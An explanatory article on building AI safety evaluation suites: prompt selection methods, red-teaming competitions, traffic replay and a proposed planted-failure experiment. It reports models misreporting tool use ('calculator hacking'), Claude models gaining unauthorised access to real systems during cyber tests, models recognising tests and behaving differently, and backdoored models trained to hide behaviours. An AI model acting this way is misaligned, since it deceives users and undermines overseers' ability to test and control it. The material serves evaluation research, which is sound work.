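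Ecologists use the overlap between two counts of animals to estimate how many animals both counts missed. The same calculation here gives 18 × 6 / 30, or about four strategies that neither side found. It assumes the two searches were independent, which is doubtful because a strategy obvious to people is probably obvious to Claude too, so the true number could be higher. On the other hand, some strategies may look unique to one side just because Anthropic compared samples of the records.

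Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, and its own model sorted the strategies. The company says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that it has redacted parts of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. Anvil also had advantages that an outsider might lack. The safeguards of the model it uses to attack blocked up to 97% of its sessions when researchers turned them on.

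The definition of success also affected the hacking results. Outside experts reported breaking the safeguards in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried. Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 because its rules required the protected model to do every step, and the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. A real attacker has no reason to follow that rule, so a suite built on it could miss attacks that combine several models.

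### When a fixed suite looks better than live use

Anthropic also used Anvil to test classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. According to 智东西, this work allows a comparison of fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic.

| Measure | Earlier safeguards | Later safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
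| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Success rate of extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

On the fixed attacks, the miss rate fell to about one-eightieth its earlier value. Adaptive attacks became only about three times as expensive, and the success rate in real traffic on Opus 5 fell by just over half. An evaluator who looked only at the fixed attacks would have thought the problem almost solved. The measures have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable, and Anthropic made other improvements over the same period. Still, we would expect this pattern when developers repeatedly fix the failures they find with a known suite.

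A small set can still be useful for comparing versions. Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The library cut evaluation time from about a day to three hours, and the versions still ranked in the same order. As with the shortened benchmarks, a good ranking does not show how many weaknesses remain.

### What public competitions add

Public competitions involve far more people than a developer can hire. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 19 red-teaming challenges since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and 147 models. In the November 2026 challenge, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

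At a success rate of 0.3%, 200 independent attempts would all fail about 55% of the time. A suite the size of our running example could easily miss the weaknesses of the strongest model in the challenge, even if its prompts were as good as the average contestant's. The real attempts were not independent, because people revise their attacks and reuse those that work.

Success was also concentrated among a minority of participants. In one set of Gray Swan's figures, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, and 1,179 of them broke a model at least once. Those 1,179 people had 157,308 successes, an average of about 133 each. The successes could come from thousands of distinct techniques or from a few that people reused.

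The figures therefore don't show how long new techniques keep appearing. Participants still broke all 24 models in the November challenge, two years after the first competition, but they might have done so largely with old techniques. To find out, researchers would have to sort successful attacks by technique and plot when each technique first appeared.

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge with eight levels, in which participants tried to get its model to answer questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams earned rewards. One team passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak. A selector based on topic would treat the eight uses of that jailbreak as different prompts, although they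 exploited the same weakness.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also build tests from ordinary traffic, an approach that OpenAI was already writing about in 2025. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from the use of an existing model, after removing identifying details.
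2. Cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, make the same count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They compared forecasts made by replaying traffic with forecasts from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where the true rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying traffic correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. The challenging prompts did so 7 times, which is close to chance.

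Quality scores based on past failures may mislead, since a new model may fail elsewhere. But random traffic was not always a better guide. For GPT-5.4, forecasts based on it were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same.

Replaying traffic also revealed a failure OpenAI had not been tracking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated audit would have detected this before release. They know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic over the period.

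The prompts that exposed this failure were easy to obtain. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on them at a rate similar to that in real use. The pool therefore contained suitable prompts before the model existed, and they were common enough for random sampling to find, but evaluators had no check for this behaviour.

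A suite of 200 prompts would still have been too small to rely on. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4. At that rate, 200 random prompts have a 7% chance of producing at least one case, and a 95% chance requires about 8,500 prompts. A k-DPP could improve on this only if the failing prompts were far from other prompts in the embedding space, and everyday questions that need some arithmetic probably aren't.

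Even a perfectly chosen suite can miss a failure if its test environment differs from the real system. The replay predicted only 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a twentieth of the true rate. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system.

Evaluators can also miss a dangerous failure that their own test produces. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. The models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes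 the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both model behaviours in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Better prompt selection would not have helped, because the tests had already triggered the failures.

### What real traffic leaves out

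No selection method can supply long tool-using sessions that the pool lacks, so the selected prompts may miss failures that depend on tools and long tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had no more than two user messages. Their forecasts were much worse for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tools or about finished work. By one measure, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. The size of the gap depends on how errors are averaged, since the mean error across all eight misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6.

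Recent traffic is a better source of rare messages from ordinary users. By OpenAI's earlier estimate, 100,000 random messages contain about ten with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A sample that size could well include a message like the router question, but a selector would still have to find it.

Much rarer failures may not appear. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation with 1 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest a form of importance sampling, but this would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that old conversations never require.

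### Prompts that look like tests

Choosing unusual prompts may also make a test easier to recognise, and a model that recognises a test can behave differently. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that this can bias results in either direction. Models may try harder to pass, or may comply more readily with a harmful request because it seems to have no real consequences.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. They showed a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether the record came from an evaluation or from real use. They also monitored the original model's written reasoning for metagaming, which is when a model reasons about how others are overseeing or grading it.

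| Source of the records | Classified as an evaluation | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |

The classifier relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, but if it does, test results could be badly misleading. Suppose a model would fail on 1 in 100 prompts but always behaves safely when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of the prompts in a suite, whether or not it would otherwise fail on them. Its failure rate in the suite falls to 1 in 10,000, and 200 prompts would miss the problem 98% of the time instead of 13%.

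Published evidence on Claude models shows why their written reasoning is an unreliable measure of whether they recognise tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, quotes the Claude Opus 4.5 system card as saying that verbalised awareness, meaning explicit remarks about being tested, increased during training and ended at a level similar to Sonnet 4.5's. Tracking these remarks cannot detect awareness that the model never puts into words. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an examination of the internals of the later Claude Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

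*Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* supports the same conclusion. In about 32,000 runs on six models, a prompt's framing predicted changes in refusals more reliably than whether the models' reasoning expressed awareness of being tested. These are correlations, so they don't establish that recognising a test caused the changes.

The pool of prompts probably affects realism more than the selector does. Nearly every prompt in a pool of traditional benchmarks looks like a test, so changing the selector makes little difference. Only about 5% of prompts in real traffic look like tests, and Williams and colleagues note that many of these come from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. If a k-DPP were three times as likely to select test-like prompts as others, they would make up about 15% of the suite, still far less than in a benchmark.

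Unusual scenarios don't have to look artificial, either. Ivanov developed LURE, a set of tests for scheming, and reports making them indistinguishable from production data. But none of these studies compared a diverse selection with a random one from the same traffic, so we don't know how much realism, if any, we would lose by using a k-DPP to increase diversity.

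## A worked design for a suite, and a test of its reach

Suppose evaluators have 50,000 candidate prompts but can run only 400. They could divide the 400 among three methods, because each can find failures that the others are likely to miss. The design below is an untested illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Part of the suite | Prompts | Purpose | What goes wrong without it |
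|---|---|---|---|
| k-DPP within risk categories | 200 | Reach uncommon kinds of prompt in the pool | Common kinds take up most of the suite |
| Random draws from real use | 100 | Estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use | Every result depends on how evaluators built and scored the pool |
| Adaptive search | 100 | Follow up answers that were nearly unsafe | The suite misses narrow failure regions and anything outside the pool |

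### Cleaning the pool

An automatic filter first flags 4,000 prompts as junk, because junk could otherwise fill most of the places in a DPP's selection, as in the earlier example. The filter may wrongly flag a confused message from someone in a crisis, so evaluators read a random 300 of the flagged prompts. If all 300 are junk, the evaluators can be 95% confident that at most about 40 of the 4,000 flagged prompts (1%) are real.

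Evaluators then group near-copies and keep one prompt from each group, which leaves 40,000 prompts. They should group only prompts that are almost identical, because Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question could make a harmful answer about 200,000 times as likely. They choose which prompt to keep at random, so every wording has some chance of being selected. They also record each group's size, which they need later to estimate averages for the original pool.

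### Quotas for risk categories

A classifier sorts the 40,000 prompts into nine risk categories and a tenth for prompts that fit none. The k-DPP draws 20 from each. Equal quotas make prompts in small categories much more likely to be drawn and those in large categories less likely. The table shows the chance of finding a cluster of five failing prompts if evaluators drew the 20 uniformly at random from the cluster's category.

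| Prompts in the category | Each prompt's inclusion probability | Chance of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A uniform draw of 200 from the whole cleaned pool would find the cluster 2.5% of the time, wherever it was. The question about a router that puts thoughts into someone's head would probably fall into the tenth category. If that category is large, evaluators should split it further.

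*FailureScope* (2026), which diagnoses models' weaknesses by testing them on clusters of tasks, gives some support for equal quotas. With 25 clusters, equal allocation did slightly better than proportional allocation at budgets of 100 or more, because it avoided undersampling small clusters. At budgets of 25 or fewer, proportional allocation worked better.

Separate draws in each category have a drawback. They can pick the same role-play trick for weapons, fraud and self-harm, because no draw takes account of the others. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016), in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, solve this with a DPP that considers only the suites that meet every quota:

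P(Y) = det(L_Y) / Σ det(L_Y′), where the sum runs over every suite Y′ that meets the quotas

Suppose evaluators want one prompt per topic from the earlier pool of four prompts, which has two topics and two techniques, but the kernel mostly measures technique.

| Method | One prompt per topic | Both techniques |
|---|---|---|
| One k-DPP for the whole pool | 59% | 84% |
| Separate draw for each topic | 100% | 50% |
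| DPP with quotas | 100% | 74% |

Kathuria and Deshpande also tried this on photographs of faces in light, medium and dark conditions, aiming to choose two from each. An ordinary k-DPP did so in only one of eight experiments, and once it chose four light photographs, one medium and one dark.

The DPP with quotas is unfortunately too slow for this design. An ordinary k-DPP can get its sum of determinants from the coefficients of a polynomial in one variable, det(L − xI). Quotas require a variable for each category:

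det(L − x₁I₁ − … − x_pI_p)

Here p is the number of categories, and I_c has ones on the diagonal for prompts in category c and zeros elsewhere. One coefficient gives the required sum, apart from its sign, but the method computes them all. Ten categories of 4,000 prompts each would give about 10³⁶ coefficients. In Kathuria and Deshpande's tests, drawing ten items from two categories of 24 items each took 79 seconds, against 2.3 seconds for an ordinary k-DPP. With four categories and about 50 items in total, the method took far too long. *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes* (2016) and *Quadratic Speedups in Parallel Sampling from Determinantal Distributions* (2022) also guarantee efficient sampling only when the number of categories is a small constant.

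The design therefore uses a separate k-DPP for each category, which amounts to setting every similarity between categories to zero. This also makes exact sampling practical, because no category has more than about 10,000 prompts.

### Scores for severity and plausibility

Evaluators rate each prompt from 1 to 3 for the harm that a bad answer could do, and from 1 to 3 for how plausible it is that someone would send it. Since a DPP squares quality scores, they set

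q = √(severity × plausibility)

The squared score then ranges from 1 to 9, which is narrow enough to keep a few prompts from dominating the draw.

Anthropic recommends that wellbeing evaluations include more and less severe cases, with a rubric to tell them apart. It also warns against choosing scenarios for shock value, which scoring on severity alone would encourage. But a rater who overlooks the delusion in the router question would give it the lowest severity, so the scores could make this failure harder to find.

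Evidence from software testing suggests that choosing by bad scores can be worse than choosing at random. *Where Does the Budget Go?* (Rostami, Sohn and Papadakis, 2026) studied how to choose mutants, which are copies of a program with small artificial errors. Testers look for tests that detect mutants because these tests may also reveal real faults. The researchers used scores learned from small programs to pick the top 2% of mutants in large ones. The resulting tests revealed the real fault 60.2% of the time, compared with 83.6% for randomly chosen mutants. Spreading the choices across lines of code raised the 60.2% to 74.1%. Category quotas might limit the damage from bad scores in a similar way.

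### Random prompts and follow-up searches

Evaluators draw 100 prompts at random from recent real conversations. If none produces a failure, the failure rate in use is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on the pool, the categories or the scores. The random prompts may also reveal a common failure that nobody thought to include in the pool.

Evaluators hold back the last 100 tests until graders have rated the first 300 answers. They then choose the ten answers that came closest to being unsafe, such as those that began to comply with a harmful request, and make ten further attempts from each. Every draft sent to the model counts towards the 100.

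Following near-failures can make finding a rare failure much more likely. Suppose the model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts, all inside a larger region of 1 in 100 where it partly complies. If we treat the first 300 prompts as random draws, they have a 95% chance of reaching the larger region. Another 100 random prompts from that region then have a 63% chance of finding a failure, which makes the overall chance 60%. Four hundred random prompts from the whole distribution would have only a 3.9% chance. If evaluators have to divide the 100 follow-up prompts among ten such regions, and only one contains failures, the overall chance drops to about 9%. If no partial compliance surrounds the failures, following near-failures has no advantage.

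Trying every variation of a near-failure is impractical. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features, such as the topic or the amount of misspelling, give over 390,000 combinations if each has five possible values. In nearly all the cases they tested, guided searches found substantially more failures than a method that worked through combinations of features.

Evaluators could divide the attempts among several attacker models. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how many of 95 known software vulnerabilities AI models could rediscover. Four passes by the best model found 65, while one pass by each of four leading models found an expected 68. Twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost of the best model's four passes. The gains in vulnerabilities found are small, and searching code for bugs may differ from searching for unsafe answers.

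### Recovering the average for the pool

The k-DPP prompts overrepresent some parts of the pool, so their raw failure rate is misleading. Suppose one category contains 900 common prompts, each with an inclusion probability of 1/90, and 100 unusual ones, each with a probability of 1/10. A suite of 20 contains ten of each, and the model fails on one common prompt and four unusual ones.

| Kind of prompt | In the pool | In the suite | Failures seen | Each failure counts as | Estimated failures in the pool |
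|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Unusual | 100 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | | 130 |

The raw failure rate is 5 in 20, or 25%. Dividing each failure by its prompt's inclusion probability gives an estimate of 130 in 1,000, or 13%.

This is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, a correction from survey statistics. It works because a failing prompt with inclusion probability π adds 1/π to the total in a fraction π of suites, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. Loonis and Mary (2015), in *Determinantal sampling designs*, note that no other fixed weights avoid bias. If evaluators chose a prompt at random to represent a group of g near-copies, the prompt's inclusion probability is the group's probability divided by g.

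The estimate from a single suite can still be far from the true rate. This one was 13%, but it would have been 4% if the model had passed the common prompt it failed, and 22% if the model had failed one more common prompt. If we treat the draws as independent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for 20 uniform random draws.

Repulsion can reduce this error, but not for an isolated failure. For an ordinary DPP, the reduction in variance that Tremblay and colleagues proved is

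Σ K_ij² / (K_ii K_jj)

When each result is a pass or a fail, the sum runs over ordered pairs of different failing prompts. The reduction is zero if only one prompt fails, and small if the failing prompts are unlike one another. Whether the same kind of result holds for every k-DPP is still an open question.

Loonis and Mary also show how to build fixed-size determinantal samples with inclusion probabilities chosen in advance. Evaluators could use this method to guarantee every prompt a minimum chance of being selected. *Two-stage indirect determinantal sampling designs* (2025) describes building suitable kernels as one of the main challenges. For a diverse suite, the kernel would also have to reflect which prompts are alike.

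Greedy selection doesn't permit this correction. If a greedy suite had produced the same five failures, each failing prompt would have an inclusion probability of 1 and count only once. The estimate would be 5 in 1,000, which treats all 980 untested prompts as safe.

### Why the average is not a rate of harm

The pool average gives every prompt equal weight, however often people send something like it, so even an exact average isn't the rate at which users receive unsafe answers. Suppose only 1 in 100 real messages resembles the prompts in the example above, and the model answers all others safely. The 13% failure rate in the pool would then mean that 0.13% of real messages get unsafe answers, or fewer if the failing prompts are ones people rarely send.

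An unsafe answer also doesn't always cause harm. One user may ignore dangerous advice that another follows, and an attacker may try again until an attack works. Estimating harm requires data on how often people send each kind of prompt and what they do with the answers. The 100 random conversations help only with the first.

Evaluators should also report each category separately, because an average can hide a complete failure in one category. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) planted seven defects in an airline customer-service agent, one of which removed its tool for cancelling reservations. The agent had previously passed three hand-written tasks that needed this tool. Without it, the agent failed all three, yet its total rose from 25 to 27 passes out of 50 because of unrelated changes. In reruns, the damaged agent failed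 all 21 attempts at the affected tasks, although the intact agent passed only three.

Yadav points out that if a defect affects b tests that the agent used to pass, in a suite of N, it can lower the overall pass rate by at most b/N. If five of the 200 k-DPP prompts concern the same risk and the model starts failing all five, the overall rate falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

### An experiment with planted failures

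The arithmetic above doesn't show whether a k-DPP finds rare safety failures in a real pool. An experiment could test this by planting failures whose number and location are known. *Domino* (2022) similarly tests methods for finding groups of inputs on which a model does badly, by generating datasets that contain such groups.

The experiment has four steps:

1. One team marks clusters of 500, 50 and 5 prompts in a pool of 50,000, which are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. It trains a copy of a safe model to answer these prompts with a harmless code word that stands for an unsafe answer. It also adds 1,000 junk prompts in place of ordinary ones.
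2. Another team, which doesn't know where the clusters are, chooses the embeddings, kernels and quality scores. It uses random sampling, a k-DPP, greedy k-centre, facility location and adaptive search, each with a budget of 400 answers. The mixed design described above can compete as well.
3. The teams count how many clusters each method finds and how much of its budget it spends on junk. A random suite would contain about eight junk prompts.
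4. They repeat the experiment with new clusters.

The team that plants the failures should define some clusters by topic and others by cause. A cluster defined by cause might contain every prompt that mentions a delusion in passing, whatever its subject. If the team instead defined clusters by closeness in an embedding, any selector using that embedding would have an unfair advantage. For some clusters, the team should also make the model show a weaker sign of failure on related prompts, to measure how much adaptive search depends on near-failures.

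As a control, the team scatters the same numbers of failures at random through the pool. A program can substitute the code word on these prompts, so the control requires no training. Every method that picks 400 different prompts without seeing any answers should have the following chances, on average.

| Failing prompts in the pool | Chance that 400 prompts include at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 | 98% |
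| 50 | 33% |
| 5 | 3.9% |

A selector that reliably did better on the control would indicate a mistake, such as information about the failures leaking to the team that built the selector.

For the smallest clusters, the researchers would need about 180 trials per method to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 4% to 12%. Adaptive search requires the model's answers, but for the other selectors this many trials is practical because the researchers can compare the chosen prompts with the list of planted failures without running the model.

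The researchers should report the share of runs in which each method finds a cluster. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares selectors on language models for code, reports the median of 30 runs. The median suits common failures, but a method that found a rare cluster in 40% of runs would have a median of zero for that cluster.

In a final round, the team that plants the failures sees the pool, kernel, quality scores and quotas, but not the random draws. It then moves the clusters of failures to where the selector is least likely to pick prompts. Facility location, greedy k-centre and any other method whose suite the team can reproduce should find none of them. Random sampling should do as well as before. The k-DPP's result would show how much of its advantage remains when an opponent knows how it works.

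### The closest published studies

No published study appears to have run this experiment. Rostami and colleagues made the most similar comparison of selectors. They used two kinds of score to choose 2% of the mutants in 1,692 small programs and in large programs with 45 real faults. FaRM scores predict which mutants will lead testers to a real fault, and Subsuming scores predict which mutants make others redundant. The table shows how often the resulting tests revealed the real fault.

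| Method | Small programs, FaRM | Small programs, Subsuming | Large programs, FaRM | Large programs, Subsuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.4% | 52.4% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Highest scores | 63.3% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 49.2% |
| Greedy DPP | 65.7% | 67.3% | 84.4% | 83.1% |
| Facility location | 66.0% | 64.1% | 77.9% | 57.8% |
| Clustering | 67.4% | 66.5% | 86.5% | 85.1% |
| One mutant per line first | 66.3% | 66.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
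| Proportional quotas for lines | 63.9% | 63.7% | 90.4% | 92.3% |

Greedy DPP selection clearly beat random choice on the small programs but only matched it on the large ones, and no method was best on both. Picking only the highest scores missed the faulty line in about half of the small programs, and most ways of spreading out the choices helped. The researchers conclude that not concentrating the choices in a few places matters much more than the exact method.

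These faults were not rare in the relevant sense, since even random choice usually revealed them. The DPP was also greedy and untuned, and for the largest programs it selected from only the 30,000 highest-scoring mutants.

Yadav's experiment is closer to testing AI systems. Suites of 30 routine scenarios detected none of the seven planted defects. Varied suites of the same size, which added edge cases and unusual but legitimate requests, detected one defect in 5 of 20 draws. This defect made the agent transfer every customer to a human. The varied suites detected the other six defects once in 120 trials. They also covered different rules of the airline's policy than the routine suites did, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

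*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in 56 models, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and tried to name its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, its success rate was 35.5%. Adding transcripts of conversations started from a fixed list of 106 instructions lowered the rate to 30.9%, while tools that used another model to write a varied set of prompts raised it to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

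The study also included something like the round with an opponent. The researchers trained the models not to confess under questioning, and the gains from varied prompts largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to question. But the investigator wrote or requested new prompts instead of selecting them from a pool, and some of the behaviours appeared in many ordinary answers.

Research on choosing images for people to label covers rare kinds of input more directly. *SIMILAR* (2021) tested selectors based on determinants and facility location on datasets with rare classes. Kothawade (2022), in *Active Data Discovery*, looked for classes missing from the labelled examples and reports gains of about 10 to 15% over earlier methods. These selectors choose images in rounds and use the labels from earlier rounds, which a single draw from a k-DPP cannot do. They are also usually meant to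 train a more accurate classifier, whereas a safety evaluator may need to find only one dangerous prompt.
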